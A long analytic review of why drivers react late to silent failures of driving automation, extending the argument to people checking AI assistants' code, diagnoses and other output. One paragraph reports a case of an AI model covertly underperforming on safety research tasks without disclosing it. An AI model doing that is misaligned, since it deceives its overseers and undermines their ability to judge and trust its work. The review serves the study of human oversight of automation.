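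Litwin and Miłkowski (2020) criticize predictive processing more broadly in *Unification by Fiat*. They argue that it is only loosely connected to the mathematics and biology that supposedly support it, and that its supporters use key terms inconsistently. They also say that researchers rarely test their models properly and often just redescribe what they already know in new terms. In their view, predictive processing's application to so many subjects is not evidence that it is true. They want its supporters to test their models against explanations that start from different assumptions.

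The driving research gives Litwin and Miłkowski some support. In the work described here, "surprise" has at least four meanings, and trust can mean either more precision or less. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues ran the kind of test that Litwin and Miłkowski ask for when they compared looming prediction with a lower gain, but such tests are unusual.

Friston accepts part of the objection. In a 2018 interview, he compared the free energy principle to Hamilton's principle in physics and said it can't be falsified. He distinguished it from specific hypotheses about how the brain works, which evidence can support or contradict. Modellers can likewise argue that their framework is a way of building models, and that each model can still be wrong.

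I find this reply convincing within its limits, because a model with fixed parameters has to fit more than one measurement. The two drivers in the example respond to a failure equally fast on average, but they should behave differently when the ACC is working. Random variation in looming will sometimes make a working ACC look as if it has failed. The driver who starts at 1 in 8 could be fooled in up to about one in seven braking events, compared with about one in 1,000 for the confident driver. Researchers could rule out one of the explanations by counting how often each driver steps in unnecessarily.

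Models of driving have also failed in practice. Schumann and colleagues report that the agent in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* would respond to sudden emergencies much faster than people do. They fixed this by adding evidence accumulation, but the new agent got some steering times wrong. They suggest that adjusting its preferences might help.

But this history also shows why critics are dissatisfied. When a model fails, researchers can add a mechanism and keep the framework. Schumann and colleagues say that evidence accumulation can in principle be seen as implicit in active inference, but they had to add it explicitly to get realistic response times. A theory of late braking has to explain response times, and in this model they depend heavily on a mechanism that works equally well without free energy. The model's success is good evidence that expectations and evidence accumulation both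 matter, but much weaker evidence for active inference as a whole.

### What would count against the predictive account

The narrower claim, that drivers respond late to silent failures because of what they have learned to predict, is easier to test than the whole framework. Researchers would have to measure or manipulate drivers' expectations before the failure, so that nobody could adjust them afterwards to fit. These results would then count against it:

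- Drivers used to a slow ACC brake no later than drivers used to a prompt one, although a separate test shows that both groups have learned how their ACC behaves.
- The time that drivers are willing to go without seeing the road, which Kujala and Lappi propose as a measure of uncertainty, has no relationship to how late they brake when ACC fails.
- Drivers respond to a silent failure no sooner in a simulator that realistically reproduces the feeling of deceleration than in one that doesn't move. Drivers who have learned to predict that feeling should notice when it is missing.
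- Researchers estimate each driver's prior and precision from how they behave while the ACC is working, but these estimates predict the response to a first failure worse than a model in which only the gain changes.
- Drivers who are certain that the automation won't respond are still as late as those who rely on it, even when both groups are equally alert and have their hands and feet in the same positions.

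No single result on this list would be decisive, because a simulator might reproduce deceleration poorly, for example, or the measure of uncertainty might be poor. But if several of these results appeared in well-run experiments, it would be hard to keep attributing the delay to prediction.

The simulator study by Lee and colleagues comes closest to the last of them. Its drivers reacted late even though they had been warned that the automation couldn't respond to hazards. But they had their hands off the wheel, and some may still have half expected the car to help.

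## What each account predicts for silent failures and alerted handovers

The drivers studied by Lee and colleagues looked at hazards just as early with automation as without it, but acted later. Their delay arose somewhere between looking and acting. A single response time can't show this, so it helps to split the response into three stages: detecting that something is wrong, working out what is wrong and what to do, and acting.

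### Timing the stages

Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, timed parts of drivers' responses separately. Thirty-two people in a German simulator used a Level 2 system that handled almost nine kilometres of country road without a mistake. The road then reached a bend with a radius of 190 metres. International rules limit such systems to a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², so the system could hold this bend only up to √(3 × 190) ≈ 24 metres per second, or 86 km/h. The car was going faster than that, so it drifted across the centre line towards an oncoming vehicle less than three seconds away.

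One driver, who had little confidence in such systems, had been steering by hand. The other 31 ended up in the oncoming lane. On average, their hands began to move 0.37 seconds after the car started to cross the line. They needed another 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and begin steering, because 29 of them had their hands on or between their knees. They reached their maximum steering angle 0.65 seconds later.

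Hand position could therefore explain some delays that researchers might attribute to expectation or arousal. Paula and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and others in which a sudden crosswind pushed the car out of its lane. Drivers using a Level 2 system took 1.27 seconds on average to steer, compared with 0.69 seconds for those driving manually. If the Level 2 drivers had to move their hands as far as Paula's drivers did, that movement would account for about three-quarters of the difference.

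### What an alert can shorten

A takeover request tells the driver that something is wrong, so it mainly shortens detection. Suppose that a driver would notice a silent failure after d seconds. If an alert comes a seconds after the failure and takes h seconds to register, it saves

d − a − h

seconds, or nothing if the result is negative. The drivers in the steering study by Mole and colleagues took about 1.1 seconds to respond to the most severe of the repeated failures and 5.8 seconds to the gentlest. If half a second of each response came after detection, an immediate alert that registers in 0.3 seconds would save 0.3 seconds in the severe failure and 5 seconds in the gentle one.

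In the bend, the alert came too late to help. The warning to take over appeared 0.35 seconds after the car began to cross the line. Many drivers were already moving their hands by then, and all of them said they had realised from the car's position that they had to act. In the researchers' earlier road tests with Volkswagen and Tesla systems, the warning came about a second after the car began to cross.

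After an early alert, the driver still has to work out what to do. In another part of the same study, the car's emergency braking mistook a turning vehicle for an obstacle and braked hard with a truck close behind. A collision warning appeared and sounded, and 26 of the 32 drivers said they took it as a signal to intervene. They should have pressed the accelerator to override the braking, but only seven did. Another seven pressed the brake, nine put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, and nine didn't move their foot at all. Half the drivers had read beforehand how to override the system, but they did no better than the rest.

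Those drivers may have failed because the warning was misleading, since people don't normally accelerate when a car warns them of a collision. But even after an accurate alert, a driver who has been out of the loop must still rebuild their predictions about the traffic.

Engström and colleagues think this may be why drivers need 5 to 7 seconds to resume control. That figure comes from a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues, but 5 and 7 seconds were the amounts of warning drivers got, not the times they needed. Drivers with less warning responded sooner but handled the situation less well. This is hard to explain if rebuilding predictions takes a fixed time, but it would make sense if predictions improve gradually and drivers in a hurry act on rougher ones.

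### Clocks that start at different moments

Researchers usually measure the response time to a takeover request from the moment of the request. A silent failure has no request, so they have to measure from some other point. Suppose one car requests a takeover seven seconds before it would hit a stalled vehicle, and its driver steers three seconds later. Another car fails silently when the stalled vehicle is three seconds away, and its driver steers after 1.9 seconds. The second driver has the shorter response time but only 1.1 seconds left before impact, compared with four for the first.

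The point from which response time is measured also matters when comparing silent failures. The 0.37-second response in the bend looks very quick, but the car had been drifting before it reached the line. If a system falls short of the cornering it needs by 0.5 m/s², the car takes two seconds to drift one metre sideways. Timing from the start of the drift would add those two seconds to every driver's response time. Lee and colleagues timed responses from the moment a pedestrian stepped into the road. With a pedestrian coming from the left, the average response was 0.6 seconds before that moment in manual driving and 0.4 seconds after it with automation.

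Even when response times are measured from the same event, a faster average may not mean fewer collisions. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (De Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reports two simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 drivers. In the second, the car ahead braked at 6.9 m/s². Drivers using adaptive cruise control (ACC) braked after 1.29 seconds on average and manual drivers after 1.53, but all five collisions happened with ACC.

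The ACC kept an average gap of 23 metres, whereas manual drivers chose about 40. We can estimate how much this matters with the earlier rule that drivers brake when the gap has shrunk by 19%, which comes from the CC drivers in the study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues:

| Condition | Average gap | Predicted braking time | Observed braking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 40 m | 1.5 s | 1.53 s |
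| Automated steering only | 41 m | 1.5 s | 1.79 s |
| ACC | 23 m | 1.1 s | 1.29 s |
| Automated speed and steering | 21 m | 1.1 s | 1.01 s |

The rule was fitted to other drivers in another simulator, but it still predicts most of the pattern from the gap alone. The ACC drivers had less room, so the danger grew faster; they weren't especially alert. To compare silent and alerted failures fairly, researchers should use the same speeds and gaps, start timing both at the same physical event, and report how much time the driver had left.

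### The predictions side by side

The table gives each account's prediction about the response to a silent failure and how well the evidence supports it. "Unclear" means that at least one study bears on the prediction but doesn't settle it. The table omits mental load because that account predicts a delay only when the driver has something else to think about.

| What changes | Driver predicted that the car would act | Driver looked elsewhere | Driver's arousal was low | Signal was weak |
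|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure is gentler | Later, but the extra delay over manual driving hardly changes: unclear | More time to look back, so fewer misses: no test found | Extra delay over manual driving grows: unclear | Later, in manual driving too: supported |
| The driver has gone longer without a failure | Later at first, then levels off: no test found | Later if other tasks compete for the eyes: supported | Later, even without new reasons for trust: unclear | No change: contradicted |
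| The driver has experienced a failure | Sooner: supported | Sooner, because the driver looks more: supported | Sooner until the alertness wears off: no test found | No change: contradicted |
| The driver's eyes are on the road | Still late: supported | No longer late: contradicted | Still late: unclear | Late only if the failure is gentle: contradicted |
| An alert comes with the failure | Much sooner if the driver is following the traffic: unclear | Much sooner if the driver was looking away: no test found | Sooner, because the alert rouses the driver: no test found | Much sooner if the failure is gentle: unclear |
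| The car usually gives an alert but doesn't this time | Later: no test found | Later, because the driver looks less: no test found | Later only if alerts let the driver relax: no test found | No change: no test found |

A contradiction here shows only that an account can't explain every late response by itself. For example, the crashes on the Volvo test track show that looking away and weak signals aren't the whole explanation, but both may still matter.

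### The same failure with and without an alert

The platooning experiment by McDonald and colleagues comes closest to directly testing alerts. One group of drivers received an audible and visual takeover request when the event began, and the other group received no request. Each driver completed four drives. In two, the vehicle ahead braked, either hard or gently. In the other two, it changed lanes to reveal a stalled car, either 5 or 10 seconds away. Because the request coincided with the event, response times measured from either one have the same starting point.

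Event severity had a large effect on response times, but the missing alert had no significant effect. The median response was slower without an alert in all four events, and the gap was largest in the milder ones. This fits the idea that alerts help most when there is little to see, but the interaction between alert and severity wasn't significant either.

If late responses come mainly from believing that the car will act, an alert should have helped much more than this. But these drivers may not have held that belief strongly, because the researchers had told them that the automation couldn't handle everything and asked them to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused. McDonald and colleagues call the results a "best case scenario" for silent failures. Drivers in the silent group also knew after the first event that the car might not alert them. The analysis left out the 11 of 256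 drives that ended in a crash, which may have removed some of the slowest responses.

Alambeigi and McDonald (2023), in *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence*, later analysed what appears to be the same experiment with different statistics. They found that drivers responded more slowly without an alert, but the average delay was too small to matter in practice. Drivers without an alert also came closer to a collision and braked or swerved harder, and these differences were large enough to affect safety.

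How response time was measured may explain how both findings can be true. The clock stopped when the driver turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way. A driver who is still unsure whether the car will cope might do that tentatively, lose another second and then have to brake hard. A driver who has just heard a takeover request is less unsure. If so, the alert shortened both stages of the response, but the usual measure of takeover time covers only the first. I think this is plausible, but testing it would require the full braking record for each driver.

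The earlier research suggests a bigger benefit from takeover requests. McDonald and colleagues reviewed takeover studies and listed the presence of a request among the four factors with the strongest effects on takeover time. Inconsistent starting points may have influenced this finding, since the review measures the time available from the request if there was one and from the critical event otherwise.

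### Drivers who knew that the automation would fail

De Winter and colleagues told their drivers that the automation was imperfect, and something that required them to intervene happened about every three minutes. The drivers had good reason to expect trouble, and they mostly responded quickly when it was easy to see. When a stop sign appeared on the screen, they braked after 0.8 to 1.0 seconds on average, with or without automation. When a pedestrian walked towards the road, they braked after 3.8 seconds with full automation and 3.7 without it. (These times are long because the pedestrian started seven seconds away and drivers could safely wait.)

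Drivers did much worse when the automation failed as the car approached a red light. The car slowed to 11 km/h and then, 12 to 20 metres before the junction, the automation switched off without alerting the driver, who had about 4 to 6.5 seconds to stop. Eight of the 24 drivers ran a red light with full automation, and ten did with a system that took over only around junctions. Four ran a red light when driving manually, although they encountered more junctions where they could have done so.

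A working system in this experiment also rolled towards red lights, slowing to about 3 km/h without stopping, so for several seconds a failed car looked much like a working one. This fits both the idea that drivers had learned to predict a slow approach and the idea that the signal of failure was weak. Low arousal is a less natural explanation, because the drives lasted only 12 minutes and the same drivers responded promptly to pedestrians. The results also suggest that a general warning that automation may fail isn't enough, and that drivers need some idea of what the failure will look like.

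### Showing drivers what the car has missed

If drivers respond late because they can't tell whether the car will act, a display of what the car has detected should help. *From Awareness to Intent* tested this with 48 drivers, each of whom practised one silent failure and then faced six more. Some saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, some a line showing its planned path, some both, and some neither. In a failure, the hazard had no box or the planned path ran straight through it.

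Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures analysed. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether they did so or on how much time they had left. The displays helped indirectly. Drivers with a display rated their situation awareness higher, and drivers with higher ratings took over more often. However, they gave these ratings after each event, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well feel more aware than someone who has just hit one, so taking over successfully might partly explain the higher ratings.

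This result counts against the idea that ambiguity causes most of the delay, but it isn't decisive. Only 12 drivers used each display, and people may be slow to notice that a box is missing. How visible the hazard was made a clearer difference. Drivers had about 1.1 seconds more to spare when the hazard was in plain view than when something initially hid it, and 0.6 seconds less at night than by day. No group received alerts, so the study can't show whether a display works better or worse than a takeover request.

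### When silence is reassuring

The predictive account makes its sharpest prediction about cars that usually do warn the driver. In such a car, hearing nothing is evidence that all is well. Let f be the chance that the automation can't cope with a particular event, and let d now stand for the share of such failures that it announces. If there are no false alarms, Bayes' rule gives

chance of failure, given silence = f(1 − d) / (1 − fd)

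Suppose f is 1 in 100. As in the earlier example, a hazard comes into view three seconds ahead, and the evidence then doubles the odds of a failure every 0.2 seconds. The table shows how long a driver takes to reach even odds that the car won't act.

| Failures announced | Chance of failure, given silence | Time to reach even odds | Time left | Silent failures per 10,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
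| None | 1 in 100 | 1.3 s | 1.7 s | 100 |
| 90% | 1 in 991 | 2.0 s | 1.0 s | 10 |
| 99% | 1 in 9,901 | 2.7 s | 0.3 s | 1 |

Each tenfold cut in the number of unannounced failures delays the driver by about 0.7 seconds in those that remain. Reliable alerts can still be a good idea. Provided that drivers respond well to the alerts, even every driver crashing in the one silent failure left in the last row would be better than crashing in two of the 100 in the first. But a manufacturer can't judge how drivers will handle a rare silent failure by testing people who have never learned to rely on the alerts.

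The effect should also depend on when the alerts normally come. Silence at the start of a bend is very reassuring if the car always requests a takeover before bends too tight for it. But if the request normally comes only after the car has crossed the line, as in the road tests by Paula and colleagues, the driver can infer almost nothing from silence before that point.

The expectancy account of attention also predicts a longer delay, because a driver who trusts the alerts has less reason to look at the road. Researchers would therefore again need eye tracking to distinguish the two accounts.

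There may be no direct test of this prediction yet. The silent group in the platooning experiment comes closest, because the researchers had told participants that the car would ask for help and had given them one practice takeover request. But a single practice request does not amount to a long record of reliable alerts.

A proper test could give all drivers the same long series of reliable alerts, so that they had equal practice and time on the road. Shortly before a silent failure, the experimenters would tell half of them that the alerts were now off and tell the rest about an irrelevant change, so that both groups heard an announcement. If drivers had been taking silence as a sign that all was well, those told that the alerts were off should respond sooner. Being told this might also make them more watchful in general, which is another reason to record where drivers look.

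### Reliance and compliance

Researchers who study alarms use a similar distinction, introduced by the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer, between compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) and reliance (carrying on when it doesn't). An alarm that misses many failures should reduce reliance, because its silence is less reassuring, while one that often sounds for no reason should reduce compliance.

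To see why, suppose that the car in the same example still announces 90% of its failures but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the events that it can handle. When the car is silent, the chance of a failure rises only slightly, from 1 in 991 to 1 in 892. But an alarm, which used to be certain proof of a failure, is now genuine only one time in 12. A driver who worked this out would become much more sceptical of alarms but would monitor the road no more than before.

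People don't separate reliance and compliance completely. In a 2007 laboratory study, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that misses seemed to affect only reliance, whereas false alarms reduced both. A driving study described in *great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, by the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA, suggests the same. Drivers spent 35% of their time looking at the traffic and the parts of the car relevant to controlling it, which rose to about 44% after a false alarm and to 54% after a silent error.

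The calculation predicts the larger rise after the silent error but not the rise after the false alarm, because a needless takeover request is no evidence that the car misses real failures. Drivers may judge the system as a whole, so that any mistake makes them trust all of it less, or the request may have reminded them that they might have to drive. Either way, an occasional unnecessary request might make drivers quicker to catch a silent failure, though at some point they would presumably start to ignore the requests.

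## Supervising AI assistants and other reliable automation

Drivers and users of AI assistants both supervise automation that is usually right, so expectation could mislead both, but they get evidence of failures in very different ways. A driver who misses a silent failure usually finds out within seconds, because the image of the vehicle ahead keeps growing. Someone who accepts a wrong answer from an AI assistant may not find out for months, if ever.

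### Why a wrong answer may not surprise anyone

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. A programmer is writing a function that detects whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. An AI writes an assertion, a line of code that tests whether the function's result is right. The assertion compares every pair of numbers except equal ones, presumably to avoid comparing a number with itself. But this also excludes two separate entries with the same value, which are as close together as numbers can get.

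To be surprised by a wrong answer, people need some independent expectation of the right one. The assertion looks like competent code, so a reader who predicted only that has no prediction error. Someone who has already worked out that a list containing 2 twice should count as "close" will see the conflict when they try that case.

Looking at an answer for longer doesn't necessarily help a reader notice that it is wrong. Suppose that 99% of right answers look plausible on a quick read, and so do 90% of wrong ones. If 1 answer in 100 is wrong, an answer that looks plausible still has a 1 in 110 chance of being wrong. A second read adds little, because the answer looks plausible for the same reasons as before. In the earlier example of an object in the road, the driver got more evidence just by watching, and the odds of a failure doubled every 0.2 seconds, but a reader has to seek out evidence,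 for example by running a test or opening a source.

Readers have some advantages over drivers. They rarely have to respond within a few seconds, and the position of their hands doesn't matter. But an assistant can get one answer wrong and the next one right, so a reader who catches one error still doesn't know where the others are.

Applying predictive processing to AI assistants is still mostly an inference. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) explains how active inference could model people using computers, but it is purely theoretical. The experiments on checking AI output had other aims, though some of their results are relevant to the theory.

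### When checking stops seeming worthwhile

Consider a developer who reviews code from an AI assistant. Let p be the estimated chance that the code is wrong, L the loss from a missed error and c the cost of a check. A check that finds every error is worthwhile only if

p × L > c

Suppose that a missed bug takes ten hours to sort out and a check takes five minutes. If the developer estimates p with Laplace's rule of succession, the expected loss falls as follows:

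| Correct results in a row | Estimated chance of an error | Expected loss without a check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 50 minutes |
| 100 | 1 in 102 | 5.9 minutes |
| 118 | 1 in 120 | 5.0 minutes |
| 300 | 1 in 302 | 2.0 minutes |

A check takes as much effort as it saves after 118 correct results and more than twice as much after 300, so a developer who stops checking isn't obviously careless.

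However, the developer may not know that all 300 results were correct. Suppose the assistant is wrong once in 100 uses and the developer's checks catch 40% of errors. The developer then has a 30% chance of seeing no errors in 300 uses, compared with 5% if the checks caught every error. At that error rate, the expected loss is six minutes per use, so a thorough five-minute check would still be worthwhile. Drivers can count failures more easily because they usually notice when an ACC doesn't brake.

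Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, analyses a more realistic case in which longer checks find more errors. If an error takes k minutes to find on average and R minutes to repair, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above

k / (L − R)

With k = 5, R = 10 and L = 600 minutes, the threshold is 0.85%. The best checking time is about 12 minutes if the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, under a minute if it is wrong 1% of the time, and zero below the threshold. In both of the first two cases, someone who follows this rule misses errors in 0.85% of tasks, because they check less as the assistant improves. A better assistant therefore saves time but doesn't reduce missed errors until its error rate falls below the threshold, when checking is no longer worthwhile.

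It takes a lot of checking to establish that an assistant is that good. Lijo calculates that a user would need to check 352 drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. A user who relied on Laplace's estimate would stop after 117. Stopping too early also wastes more time than stopping too late. In this example, if the assistant is wrong often enough to justify checking in either case, a user loses 33.5 minutes per task by underestimating its error rate tenfold, and about 7 by overestimating it tenfold.

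Lijo tested part of this model on an AI reviewer that checked figures in short business briefs. When the prompt understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. This result supports the model's logic but is weak evidence about people, because the reviewer was an AI with explicit instructions about costs.

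A good record on one kind of task can also mislead users about another. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that one of the company's models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it. A user who had accurately judged the model's other work could still have expected too much of it on these tasks. Such underperformance is also hard to catch because the work need not contain a false statement. To notice it, a reviewer has to know how well the task could have been done.

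### Looking, testing and still missing the error

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran one of the closest equivalents to the driving experiments. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python programming each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, an AI that writes and edits code by itself. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent defect that the check didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

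Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). After 79% of their misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required check, such as testing the code again or asking the agent about it. But only 35 of these cases produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant didn't realise what the evidence meant. In one task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, provided the participant knew the balance should be zero.

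The agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks, so low expectation of failure does not explain these misses well. Low arousal doesn't seem to explain them either. Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not differ reliably between the defects that participants fixed and those they missed, although averages over a whole task could hide brief lapses. Eye movements were not a reliable guide to whether participants had noticed a defect, since they could look at the problem without catching it, like the drivers on the Volvo test track. Participants spent longer on the tasks in which they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but they presumably spent some of that time fixing it.

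Kaufman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written assertions, half of them wrong. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the wrong ones, which is about chance. They were equally confident in both cases.

Larger errors are easier to catch, as the weak-signal explanation predicts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had altered some of the ratings to make them wrong. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

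### Doctors and wrong advice

In several studies, researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnosis than those who got unaltered suggestions. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the suggestions.

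*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The ten correct suggestions may have contributed to these drops, but we can't tell how much without another group that saw errors from the start.

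Other studies report much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%.

These low rates include all the cases in which the AI was right, so they don't measure how well people resist bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the data to calculate both an overall rate and a rate for cases in which the AI was wrong. Forty-six doctors answered dermatology questions, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions (3%). But when they had started with the right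 answer and the AI was wrong, they abandoned theirs in 17 of 48 cases (35%). Overall, the AI still raised accuracy from 71% to 83%. As an assistant improves, the share of all decisions changed from right to wrong should fall even if people get no better at noticing its errors.

### What people learn from the errors they see

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

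People therefore relied only slightly less on a tool that made more errors. If they had expected to succeed as often as the tool had in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents on average. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, so the low bids may partly reflect doubts about themselves. The bids also don't measure how willing people were to check the tool.

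*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites research from 2008 showing that people check an automated aid's advice more after they have seen it make a mistake. The extra caution may not last. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers describe the result as suggestive. In the simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, however, drivers braked sooner at the second ACC failure than at the first, although the system had worked twice in between.

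Feedback on participants' own work may have had a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Their checks were better targeted, though not more frequent. Practice could also explain the improvement, because every participant received the feedback.

### Searching for rare targets

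Research on rare targets comes closer to testing the effect of expectation alone. People who search X-rays or airport baggage miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and analyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones.

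Each image showed a single cell, so the students probably weren't looking in the wrong place. Boredom doesn't explain the result well either, because another group did the task for just as long when 90% of the cells were cancerous and made the opposite mistake, calling too many healthy cells cancerous.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, shows how expectation could cause these misses. Suppose that an image gives the viewer a certain amount of evidence of cancer. The amount follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for healthy cells and 2 for cancerous ones. A viewer who wants to be right as often as possible should call a cell cancerous when the evidence is above

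cutoff = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − p) / p]

where p is the share of cells that are cancerous.

| Share of cells that are cancerous | Best cutoff | Cancerous cells missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 99% |

The viewer sees equally well in all three rows. At 10%, raising the cutoff from 1.0 to 2.1 more than triples the misses but cuts total mistakes by more than half, because it prevents so many false alarms. Whether this is sensible depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad, the best cutoff at 10% goes back to 1.0.

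A similar shift could affect someone reviewing an assistant that is wrong once in 1,000 uses. Even a reviewer who read the code carefully would no longer think a slightly odd line was worth investigating. This is only an analogy, since the students were judging cells, not an AI's work.

Asking more people may not solve the problem. In the 10% condition, a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than the average student did, because when most students miss a cell, they outvote those who see it.

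### Planting errors

Planting known errors among real ones makes errors seem more common. Epping and colleagues tested this idea with 290 people on a platform where users classify medical images for prizes. In the images that needed classifying, 20% of the cells were cancerous. People also classified images with known answers and got feedback on them. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in these feedback images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the rest. But they also raised more false alarms, and a third of the images they classified already had known answers.

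*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used in a programming course. When an AI assistant wrote correct code, the system tried to replace it with a version containing a small bug. The 917 students edited the code directly more often after a planted bug than after one that arose from their own instructions, and their next attempt succeeded more often. The study shows that planted bugs can give people practice in repairing code. It does not show that they help people catch rare silent errors, because the students knew that the assistant was likely to make mistakes and automatic tests told them when the code had failed.

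Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) inserted 100 errors into scientific papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was too easy, and making good ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Reviewers who practise on obvious errors may learn to find only those. Reviewers will also miss some planted errors, so an organisation needs a reliable way to remove them before anyone uses the work.

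### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

If people need an independent expectation to notice a wrong answer, writing down their own answer before seeing the AI's should help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment.

But people who answer before seeing the AI's response don't always stick to a correct answer. The doctors studied by Chanda and colleagues all answered first. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the AI's sources supported a wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one source did. Having their own answer let the doctors notice the disagreement, but they still had to decide which answer was right. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to see convincing sources,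 so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

The order in which people and AI give their opinions may also matter less than whether people use AI at all. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested ways of using AI for diagnosis with 70 clinicians. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

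Answering first takes time, and writing a whole program before reading the assistant's version would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. A developer could instead first write down the correct result for one or two difficult cases, such as a charge followed by an equal refund. Dissanayake and colleagues' study suggests this could work, but they did not test it as a remedy.

### Showing evidence and uncertainty

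*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for checking AI answers about a document: relevant passages from the document and an explanation written by an AI. Both made checking more efficient without reducing overall accuracy. But people relied less on the AI when they saw the passages and more when they saw the explanation, and this greater reliance went along with poorer detection of the AI's errors.

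This fits the idea that people need independent evidence, since readers can form their own view from a passage, whereas an explanation is another confidently worded text to accept. Kaufman and colleagues likewise found no overall benefit from adding comments that explained the assertions, and poor comments raised programmers' confidence.

A clearer display may not make people more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed an agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

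Another approach is to use the AI's uncertainty to decide what people should check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a system in which people rated only the examples where the AI's confidence was low. This saves a lot of work, but it leaves the AI's high-confidence errors unchecked. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that older coding agents sometimes submitted a wrong solution in all five attempts at a problem. A display that measured uncertainty by whether repeated attempts agreed would have shown these solutions as reliable.

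### Warnings, and what people infer from their absence

General warnings that AI makes mistakes probably add little, because most people already know. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans and found that awareness of such mistakes was high and that many people said they checked AI output. But a check helps only if it can reveal the error. Running AI-written code, for example, reveals a crash but may miss a wrong number. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), over half of 527 accounts from researchers mentioned running the code, while automated tests and review by another person were rare.

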